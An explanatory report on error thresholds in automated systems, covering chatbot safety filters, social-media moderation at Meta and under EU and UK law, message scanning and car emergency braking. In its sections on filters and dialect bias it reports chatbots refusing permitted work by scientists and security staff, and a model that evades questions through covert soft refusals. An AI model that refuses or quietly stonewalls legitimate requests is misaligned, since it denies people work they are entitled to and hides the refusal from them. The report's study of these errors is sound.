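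The harm from each kind of error also differs between the groups. A needless fallback hurts a professional more, because she needs the abilities that the weaker model lacks, and this raises her threshold. But a verified person who means harm probably has a laboratory and the training to use it, so a miss may also be more damaging. If it is ten times as damaging, the threshold for verified users falls to about 0.01%, and the question at 0.005% still passes, though not by much. A company that runs such a programme therefore needs to know how good its vetting is, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate.

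OpenAI started its programme for security work on 5 February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it concedes that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work", and gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in one's own code, which can come from a defender or an attacker. Individuals verify their identity, businesses can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only tier. Users at every level are still forbidden to steal data, spread malware or carry out unauthorised testing. For the life sciences, OpenAI admits only institutions that have a service agreement with it, and it reviews their biosafety and security controls.

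Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Verified life scientists use the Mythos version of the model with filters adapted to professional research, while the other safeguards stay on. When Fable 5.1 came out, the first participants had just enrolled, and only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to partners abroad. Until that happens, a researcher's nationality or employer can matter more than the content of her requests. The life-sciences programme vets organisations, so students and independent researchers mostly stay under the general threshold, however harmless their work.

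## Social-media moderation: Meta's thresholds and the British and EU rules

Anthropic publishes how often its filters intervene, but not what share of those interventions are mistakes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published an estimate of that share for its own moderation since December 2025. In January 2025, it had raised the thresholds of its automated systems because it thought the systems were removing too many harmless posts. Social networks must also follow British and EU laws on classifier errors, but none of these laws yet sets a maximum error rate.

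### From a score to an action

A platform scores each new post separately for each policy area, such as hate speech, nudity or terrorism. If the scores are low, the post stays up. At higher scores the platform can demote the post (show it to fewer people), send it to a human reviewer, or remove it at once. Each action needs its own threshold, and the thresholds differ between areas because a missed terrorist video does more harm than a missed insult.

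The cost formula from the opening section extends to this case. Count a wrong removal as 1 and a missed violation as $m$. Suppose that a review costs 0.05, that the reviewer always decides correctly, and that a violating post does half its harm before the reviewer gets to it. If the post breaks the rules with probability $p$, leaving it up costs $pm$, removing it costs $1-p$, and reviewing it costs $0.05+0.5pm$. The cheapest choices are:

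| Invented policy area | Cost of a miss ($m$) | Leave up | Send to review | Remove at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1 | Below 10% | 10% to 63% | Above 63% |
| Incitement to violence | 20 | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 8.6% | Above 8.6% |

In the second area, the platform should remove a post that has a 90% chance of being harmless, because the post could do too much damage while it waits for a reviewer. The middle band also depends on the number of reviewers. If reviewers are so scarce that a review counts as a loss of 0.25, the band for insults disappears and the platform removes everything above 50%.

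Like Anthropic's fallback, demotion is a milder action with a lower threshold. If demotion harms the author a fifth as much as removal does and prevents half the harm from the post, and no reviewer is available, it is the action with the least expected harm for insults when the probability of a violation is between about 29% and 62%.

Platforms can also automate the decision to leave a post alone. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company uses large language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is highly confident that they break no rule, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

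### What Meta changed in January 2025

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. That estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, blamed scanning for every kind of violation, which he said had led to "too many mistakes".

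Meta continues to search automatically for illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, it now relies more on user reports before acting. Where it still removes posts automatically, it has raised the confidence threshold and in some cases requires several layers of review. It also said it would drop most automatic demotions and require more confidence for the rest. It switched off some systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, which has the same effect as setting a threshold no post can reach. It still hides less serious material, such as bullying, from teenagers without waiting for a report.

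Meta has since added detection to protect children. Its *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes a language model that looks for advertisements that seem harmless but direct people to illegal material elsewhere. A classifier that judged only the advertisement would miss these, so Meta also examines where the link leads.

A platform that waits for user reports makes its users the first stage of a cascade. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, and users report 10% of violating posts and 0.1% of the rest. A reported post then has about a 9% chance of breaking the rule, roughly 90 times the chance for an average post, so a report is strong evidence. But 90% of violating posts never reach the second stage, however accurate its classifier is. That share will be higher in places where nobody is likely to object, such as a private group whose members all enjoy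 the same abuse.

### Meta's figures on mistakes

Meta reported that it halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

A platform can halve its mistaken removals by halving all its removals, without becoming more accurate. EMARKETER reports that Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million pieces of bullying and harassment, down from 7.9 million. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that the numbers look better partly because Meta is looking for fewer violations.

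Precision is a better measure because a fall in removals alone doesn't improve it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. The share of wrong removals has therefore probably fallen from between 10% and 20% to about 9%. If the rough estimate for 2024 is comparable, that is a real improvement, but much smaller than it appears from the American figures.

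To estimate precision, people review a sample of the content that Meta has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie, and that the measure covers most but not all enforcement actions. The reviewers apply Meta's own rules, so a removal counts as correct whenever those rules forbid the post. Since the sample contains only content that Meta acted on, precision does not measure how much violating content Meta missed.

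Meta also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025. That figure is close to a false-positive rate and is of the same order as the refusal budget Anthropic set for its filters. Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article on a conservative American news site. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

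### Meta's figures on misses

Meta tracks what gets through with a measure it calls prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. It counts views that happen before Meta removes a post. This measure therefore rises if users post more violating content or if Meta misses more of it, and it doesn't distinguish between the two.

In most policy areas, Meta reports little change since January 2025. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook:

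| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

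The share tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributes the first rise, but not the later ones, partly to its new caution about mistakes. New labelling practices can raise the measured share without changing what people see, so the true increase is probably smaller. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would start using AI to measure prevalence, which makes the latest figures harder to compare with the older ones.

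By contrast, the share of Facebook views that were of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. Because overall precision held steady, a better classifier seems a more likely cause than a lower threshold, although the overall figure can't confirm that for one policy area.

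The flat prevalence figures for other areas are also compatible with people seeing more of what Meta's old rules prohibited. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct as well as its thresholds, and a post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation. Anthropic's count of false positives similarly fell when the company permitted requests that its filters had previously blocked.

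### What outsiders found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, reported in June 2026 that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, 2026). A day later, *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (eNCA, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described a watchdog's finding that violent threats against members of Congress on Facebook had risen steeply after Meta eased moderation. The two articles probably concern the same study, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

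Abuse of politicians also rises and falls with political events, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from Meta's decisions. The finding is compatible with Meta's flat averages because comments aimed at members of Congress are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Even a fourfold increase in abuse among them would barely change an average across all views.

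Some critics object more to the new rules than to the thresholds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wrote that Meta was relaxing its rules selectively, in particular by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. It also argued that sincere reforms can protect both free expression and marginalised users.

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, said in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not made public what human-rights checks, if any, it had carried out. The Board also wanted Meta to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. A single global threshold has uneven effects because it produces more misses where violating posts are more common, and each miss may do more harm in a war.

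The Oversight Board also corrects individual misses. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a faked video of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees. Its cases are a small selection, so they don't show how often such misses happen.

### What the laws require about errors

| Rule | Applies to | Requirement | Type |
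|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 (EU) | All automated moderation | Publish indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate | Disclosure |
| Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act (UK) | Matching of known illegal images | Balance precision and recall | Process |
| Technology Notices under the same act (UK) | Terrorism and child sexual abuse content | Use technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy | Standards not yet in place |
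| Temporary scanning rules (EU) | Voluntary scanning of private messages for child abuse | Limit errors as far as possible, correct them and report them | Process and disclosure |

### The Digital Services Act: error rates on a common template

Online services in the EU must publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, including what the European Commission calls "the accuracy and rate of error" of their automated systems. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must report twice a year and give the accuracy for each official language. The law doesn't set a minimum accuracy.

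Companies first used a common template for their DSA transparency reports covering the second half of 2025, which were due at the end of February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compared the reports of eight social networks in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). The researchers are independent, but the error figures come from the platforms.

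The figures are hard to interpret without knowing what content each platform tested its systems on, which can be partly worked out. Let $A$ be the accuracy, the share of all test items that the system judged correctly, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall. If a share $\pi$ of the test items broke the rules, the missed violations make up $\pi(1-R)$ of the set and the wrongly flagged items $\pi R(1-P)/P$. Together they must equal $1-A$, so

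$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R(1-P)/P}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Below 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Below 2% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
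| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

TikTok and X apparently tested their systems on collections made up mostly of violating content, perhaps posts that somebody had already flagged. High recall is easier to achieve on such collections because they leave out violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's test items seem to have been much closer to ordinary posts, so its 52% may be the most realistic recall in the table even though it looks like one of the worst. At Facebook's settings, for every 100 violations, the system catches 52 and wrongly flags about two harmless items. One would expect these results from a company that has decided to act only when it is confident. But there is no figure on the same template from before January 2025 to show whether recall has fallen.

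A system that never flagged anything would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube's recall implies that it finds about one in 670 violations, but its separate figures for advertisements give a recall of 99.96%. The difference probably comes more from how YouTube calculated the numbers than from what it catches. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same test, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall can't have an accuracy below about 89%. The company may have averaged several classifiers, and if other companies did the same, the implied shares in the table are only rough.

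Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms often left out the breakdown by language, which would show whether a classifier works well in English but badly in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

The platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, but the counts there often differ from those in the platforms' own reports. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, while the database contains 170,000. Without a reliable count of removals, a precision figure can't give the number of wrongly removed posts. For Facebook, the two counts are close, at 172 and 184 million, and 96% precision would mean about 7 million mistakes in six months if it applied to every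 action.

Facebook's 96% is also higher than the 91% Meta reports worldwide. The two figures can differ because the European one covers automated systems, while the worldwide one includes other countries and decisions by human reviewers.

The act also requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content. Meta made reporting easier for its EU users in November 2026, according to *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026). Now that more of Meta's moderation depends on reports, an easier reporting form can reduce misses about as directly as a better classifier can.

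### The UK codes: a balance without a number

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice on how they can comply. The first codes have been in force since March 2025 and recommend hash matching for images of child sexual abuse.

Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) explains that hash matching converts a harmful image into a digital fingerprint, or hash. The platform compares the fingerprint of each new image with a list of known ones. Ofcom recommends perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints, so cropping or compressing a picture doesn't hide it. The platform sets the threshold by deciding how many differences still count as a match. With 256-bit fingerprints, for example, it might accept up to 30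 differing bits. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent lookalikes.

Ofcom's codes advise providers to configure the matching technology to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. Providers should consider the risk of the material it detects appearing on their service, the share of matches that are false positives, and how well their other checks catch those errors. People should review an appropriate proportion of the matches.

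These are roughly the inputs to the cost formula. A service where abuse images are rare will have a larger share of false positives among its matches at any given setting, which is a reason to demand a closer match. But the codes don't specify how much weight a false positive should get relative to a miss. Two services with the same technology and risk could therefore choose quite different operating points and both argue that they had complied.

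On 18 May 2026 Ofcom decided to extend the recommendation, so that certain services should now also match intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes. *Detecting intimate image abuse* (Ofcom, 2026) gives the reasons. The government laid the amendment before Parliament on 1 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and MLex expected it to take effect in the autumn (*Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK*, 2026). A service may ignore the recommendation if it can show that other measures meet the same duty (Figueiredo, *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines*, 2026).

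With intimate images, even a perfect match to a listed image can be a false positive. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whoever posts it, but an intimate picture of an adult may be legal when she posts it herself and illegal when her former partner does. A perfect match can also be a false positive if somebody has put an innocent picture on the list by mistake. Accuracy therefore depends on how the list is run as much as on the threshold.

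Hash matching also finds only known images. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services should assess whether suitable technology exists to detect new abuse images, fraud and content that encourages suicide, and use it if so. Detecting this material requires classifiers that can judge new content, and they make more mistakes than matching does. In May 2026 MLex reported that Ofcom planned to decide on the wider package of proposals later in the year.

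Ofcom has a stronger power in reserve, the Technology Notice, which it could use to require a company to adopt accredited technology against terrorism or child abuse content. Ofcom published its final advice on the notices in May 2026. Before it can issue one, the Secretary of State must approve and publish minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit technologies that meet them. Of the rules discussed here, this is the most likely to produce a fixed number. A classifier could easily meet a minimum precision alone by using a very high threshold, so a useful standard would also have to set a minimum recall on the same test material.

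### The EU rules on scanning private messages

EU privacy law generally forbids messaging and email services from examining what their users send. Since 2021, a temporary exception has allowed them to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. The technology must be reliable enough to keep its error rate as low as possible, and providers must correct the consequences of any errors without delay and report their error rates.

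The phrase "as low as possible" is strict, but the limit it sets is unclear. Any provider can reduce its false positives to almost nothing by flagging almost nothing. Because scanning is voluntary, a provider may also stop altogether without breaking any rule, though it would then miss everything.

The expected error depends heavily on the method. Abuse images are rare among private pictures, so most of the pictures flagged by a classifier that looks for new ones would probably be harmless, as with the chatbot filter in the opening section. Matching pictures against a list of known abuse images would produce far fewer false alarms but find no new ones.

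The evidence from actual scanning is weak. The European Commission evaluated the scanning in its *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). *Chat control evaluation report*, by Patrick Breyer, a former German member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, quotes the Commission's admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether it is proportionate. Breyer also reads the Commission's report as showing significant error rates. The missing data are a problem for supporters of scanning too, since they can't show that the errors are few.

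In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension of the exception by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exception expired on 3 April. For more than three months, providers had no specific EU legal basis for voluntary scanning, whatever their error rates. A replacement was adopted on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

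The new rules run until 3 April 2028, while the EU negotiates a permanent law. CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) notes that they exclude messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Under this change, which the Parliament had insisted on, the exception does not permit providers to scan such messages at any threshold.

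## Who pays for false positives

When Meta raised its moderation thresholds in 2025, people who post harmless things ran less risk of losing them, and people whom abusive posts target ran more risk of seeing them. A company that sets a threshold usually pays only part of the cost of either error. Let $a$ be the share of a false positive's cost that falls on the company, and $b$ the share of a miss's cost. The cheapest threshold for the company is then

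$$t = \frac{a\,C_{fp}}{a\,C_{fp}+b\,C_{miss}}.$$

If the two shares are equal, this is the same threshold as before, even if both shares are tiny. So the company can choose well without bearing the full cost of its errors, as long as it bears the same share of each kind. In the earlier case, a miss costs 99 times as much as a false positive and the best threshold is 1%. A company that bears a tenth of the cost of false positives and half the cost of misses will set its threshold at about 0.2%. If it instead bears half the cost of false positives and a twentieth of the cost of misses, it will set the threshold at about 9%.

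### Who bears each error

| System | Who sets the threshold | Who pays for a false positive | Who pays for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Carmaker, within legal limits | The driver and whoever is following | The pedestrian, or the people in both vehicles |
| Chatbot filter | AI company | The user | Mostly outsiders, such as the owner of a hacked network |
| Social-media moderation | Platform | The poster and would-be readers | The people the post attacks, and its audience |
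| Scanning for child abuse images | Platform | The account holder and family | The child in the picture |

A driver has to put up with needless braking and may be hurt if the car fails to stop for a lorry, so both errors affect her. A pedestrian is affected only by misses and has no say in which car is coming. A chatbot's customers get almost all the false positives, while the misses mostly hurt other people, so customer complaints push the company only towards a higher threshold. A social network can hear from both the poster and the person under attack because both are users, although someone who leaves because of abuse may never explain why.

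### The vehicle behind

A driver who runs into the car in front has traditionally been blamed for following too closely, a rule that phantom braking makes look unfair. Aladro (2026), in *Los frenazos fantasma de los coches amenazan la regla vial*, reports that the Dutch insurer DAS is already handling such crashes, including one in which a car braked hard for a branch and the car behind hit it. If the following driver proves that the braking was unjustified and negligent, he is no longer presumed at fault, but the law then holds the driver in front responsible for not correcting the machine. The manufacturer pays only if somebody proves a defect, and the proof is in the car's internal records, which manufacturers rarely hand over without a court order.

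The worst injuries are likely to fall on motorcyclists, as they did in the Zoox collisions. Caradisiac's *Les freinages fantômes* advises riders to leave far more than the usual two seconds behind modern cars and to ride off-centre so that they can swerve. The article exaggerates how fast a car can stop (from 130 km/h, even very hard braking takes nearly four seconds), but the advice is sensible. Riders who follow it have to change how they ride because of false positives in other people's cars, even if no crash happens, and accident statistics won't record that burden.

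In April 2025 a Peugeot 208 braked fully at about 120 km/h on a French motorway with nothing in front of it, and the car behind hit it, according to Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026). After the driver spoke to local media, more than 300 other people had come forward with detailed accounts by the middle of the year. Like the American complaints, these accounts can't show how often phantom braking happens.

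### The people whom filters flag most

Most false positives from chatbot filters affect people whose ordinary work looks like an attack. The refusal tests on chemistry and protein design showed this for scientists. For security staff, most of the evidence from outside the companies is anecdotal. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, on Daniel Vaughan's blog, lists at least ten complaints that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, filed on a public tracker between April and July 2026. Many came from security staff and system administrators. According to the blog, an update on 9 July made the tool treat routine uploads of code to a private repository as data theft, and OpenAI reversed it four days later. These complaints can't establish an error rate, and the blog is one developer's reading of them. But a classifier that reacts to words such as "token" and "payload" will interrupt people who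 use those words every day.

Speakers of some dialects have a similar problem, which researchers have known about for longer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early work. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data sets were up to two times more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. When told a tweet's likely dialect, labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter data sets and found the bias in all five.

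A single threshold turns a small shift in scores into a large gap in errors. In the bell-curve example, suppose the harmless posts of one group centre on 0.5 instead of 0:

| Threshold | False positives, most users | False positives, shifted group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 13% | 2.5 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 0.26% | 5 |

Raising the removal threshold reduces wrong removals for everybody, and by more in absolute terms for the shifted group, but that group's relative disadvantage grows. A platform that raises its thresholds could therefore truthfully report fewer wrong removals while a growing share of them affects the shifted group.

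Some recent models still show the shift. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, scores African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". These ratios compare average scores, and the ratio of wrong removals also depends on the threshold. Emotion classifiers have the problem too. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one such model wrongly detected emotions in 25% of cases when a text had few dialect features and 60% when it had many, and the best models tended to over-predict anger and disgust.

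The evidence for chatbots is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. These models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on mainstream ones, and they steered conversations towards mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested refusals by Gemma-3, an open model from Google, with about 2,200 prompts per user profile. It counted soft refusals, in which the model evades the question without openly declining. The rate was 5.3% for prompts in African American English and 4.3% for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the user stated an identity, the rate rose to 28.6% for Black users and 20.0% for white ones. Gemma-3 openly refused only 38 times in the experiment, so an audit that counted only open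 ones would have missed nearly all of the refusals.

### The pedestrians whom detectors miss

Pedestrian detectors also make more errors on some groups, but here the harmful error is missing a person. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight published detectors, including YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, on four sets of street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. The detectors that were best overall still missed about a quarter of the children, compared with one adult in 20.

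Children were only 591 of the 20,115 people whose age the researchers labelled, so the exact figures are uncertain, but their direction is reliable. The likely cause is size, since most of the missed pedestrians took up few pixels, as children do. If so, a car approaching a child will often detect her late rather than never. A child 1.1 metres tall appears as large at 32 metres as a 1.7-metre adult does at 50 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers those 18 metres in about 1.3 seconds, roughly the time an emergency stop needs.

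The same study found no significant average gap in miss rates by sex or skin tone. At night, however, the detectors missed 36.6% of women, 33.2% of men and 63.2% of children. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people.

These are research models that judge single images, not the systems in cars on sale. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that earlier detectors did clearly worse on children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) included newer detectors from the YOLOv12 family, but it looked at posture and hidden body parts instead of age. Parked cars hide the legs first, and the paper found that hiding the legs hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body.

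Tests of whole cars are harder to compare. In American Automobile Association (AAA) tests of four 2019 models, the cars hit child dummies in 89% of runs and adult dummies in 60%, WhichCar reported. But the tests differed in more than age, because the child ran out from between two parked cars and the adult simply crossed the road, according to The Truth About Cars' *Reportedly Terrible* (2019). Cars have also improved since then, with avoidance at night rising from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AAA (2025).

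Reflective clothing may keep some cars from braking for road workers at night. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5, both 2023 models, didn't slow at all in the dark for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, like those on roadwork clothing. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one, whatever the dummy wore. So the problem is solvable, but road workers don't choose which cars drive past them.

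ISO 21448 rules out unreasonable risk to specific groups of road users, but a developer can check for such risk only with data that identifies those groups. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) notes that PIE and JAAD, two widely used pedestrian video datasets, have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users.

### A father's photographs

Most false positives waste seconds or minutes. In one of the worst documented cases, a man lost his email, phone number and family photographs, and the police investigated him. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) calls him Mark. In February 2021, Mark's small son had a painful swelling on his genitals. Mark photographed it, and his wife sent some of the pictures to the doctor at a nurse's request. His phone also copied the pictures to Google's cloud storage, where a classifier that recognises previously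 unknown abuse images flagged them. Google disabled his account two days later.

Under Google's procedure, a human reviewer would have confirmed the mistaken flag. Google then searched the rest of the account and reported Mark to the American clearing house for child abuse reports. San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't tell Mark, because his phone number and email address had stopped working along with the account. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December.

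He had lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. He also couldn't receive the security codes for his other online accounts, so he was locked out of many of them. Google refused his first appeal within days, then refused a second that included the police report. The same thing happened that week to a father in Houston who was in the middle of buying a house. Police cleared him too, but he didn't get his account back.

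Google stood by both decisions. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures, and that they had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it probably showed a family morning with his wife and son. The reporter, who saw the photographs, found it understandable that Google had flagged them.

A higher threshold would probably not have spared him, because the classifier could assess the pictures but not why they were taken, and they would score high whoever had taken them. The mistake did so much harm because a single judgement triggered the loss of the account, the search and the report together. These actions do very different amounts of damage, so by the cost formula each needs its own standard of evidence. Restoring the account after the police had cleared him would have been little burden to Google.

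No one knows how often this happens. The EFF guesses, without data, that Google has wrongly accused hundreds or thousands of users. It also cites two checks by other companies. LinkedIn confirmed abuse material in only 31 of 75 accounts reported to EU authorities in the second half of 2021, and a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts found that 75% had shared the images without malice, for example out of outrage. The Facebook figure measures intent, so the classifier may have been right that the pictures were abuse images even where the report was wrong about the person's motives.

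### Drivers who switch the system off

A false positive can also cause misses later, if it persuades a driver to turn the system off. Suppose a carmaker lowers its threshold so that emergency braking catches 90% of dangerous situations instead of 80%, but the extra false alarms raise the share of drivers who switch it off from 7% to 20%. The share of dangerous situations the system catches across all cars then falls from 74% to 72%. The roads become slightly more dangerous, and pedestrians bear some of the risk created by drivers who switch the system off.

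The best evidence on how many drivers switch off emergency braking comes from checking cars instead of asking their owners. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, had observers check the settings of cars brought in for service at dealerships around Washington, DC. Emergency braking was on in 93% of the 293 cars they could check for it. The sample includes only cars that remember the driver's choice. Many new models switch the system back on at every start, so the share of all cars driven with it off is probably below 7%.

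Surveys give much higher figures, partly because their questions are looser. In Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, 34% of British owners said in January 2025 that they turned emergency braking off at least some of the time. Carscoops reports 21% from another British survey in summer 2026. Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows* gives 16% for all drivers, but this appears to be a share of the one in five who turn anything off, which would be about 3% of drivers. ETSC, a European road-safety group, reports in *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) that only 5% of more than 500 truck drivers in Germany said they switch emergency braking off, while 56% switch off lane keeping.

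In an early IIHS check of Hondas, drivers had turned off lane warnings in two-thirds of the cars but collision warning in only one car, Automotive Fleet reported. The contrast is informative because the same drivers had both systems, and lane assistance intervenes far more often in ordinary driving. But IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) found lane systems on in 87% of cars, compared with 51% eight years earlier. Many manufacturers had replaced the beeps with vibrations, but they had also moved the off switch into a menu, so part of the increase is probably due to the inconvenience of turning the systems off.

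None of these figures isolates phantom braking as the reason, but for a few drivers it clearly is. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’* quotes a woman who says she has to disable emergency braking every time she uses her car.

### Users who go elsewhere

A chatbot user who is tired of refusals can move to a less guarded model. Such models are easy to find. Mistral Large 3, for example, refused almost nothing in RefusalBench. It is hard to tell from outside how many users leave for this reason, since neither the company they leave nor the one they join sees why they switched.

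False positives have different consequences for chatbots than for cars. A driver who turns off emergency braking because it reacted to a shadow loses its protection when a real pedestrian steps out. A harmless virologist who switches chatbots after a refusal costs the company revenue but lets no attack through, because he was never going to build a weapon. Security work is a partial exception, because a defender who gives up on the better model may miss a flaw that someone else then finds. An attacker who switches can still get help, so blocking him reduces the risk only to the extent that the next model is less useful to him.

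### Appeals and liability

An American driver can complain to NHTSA. She gets nothing directly from the complaint, but if it leads to a recall, every owner can get a free repair. If she is hurt in a crash, she can sue the manufacturer, but she has to show that a defect caused the crash, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence.

French drivers have also had trouble proving that their cars braked needlessly. They can report incidents to the transport ministry for investigation through an online form, *Signalements freinages intempestifs* (Ministère de la Transition écologique). In the National Assembly, Daubié asked how drivers can prove what happened, in *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, and Rolland asked about making manufacturers or repairers liable and publishing a yearly report on incidents. In June 2026 several drivers brought a group action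 before the court in Aix-en-Provence, according to Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026). Their lawyer wants to identify everyone who might be responsible, possibly including the device suppliers. A newer EU product liability directive should help later claimants. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence.

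People who post on social networks have better-defined rights in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must tell the author why and allow at least six months for a free internal appeal, which software alone can't decide. The author can then go to an independent settlement body, usually for little or no money. If the author wins, the platform pays the body's fee but doesn't have to follow its decision. Someone who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up, so the procedure covers misses as well as false positives. But the right to appeal generally applies to services that spread content to the public, so a European in Mark's position, with private photographs in cloud storage, would be entitled to reasons but probably not to the settlement body.

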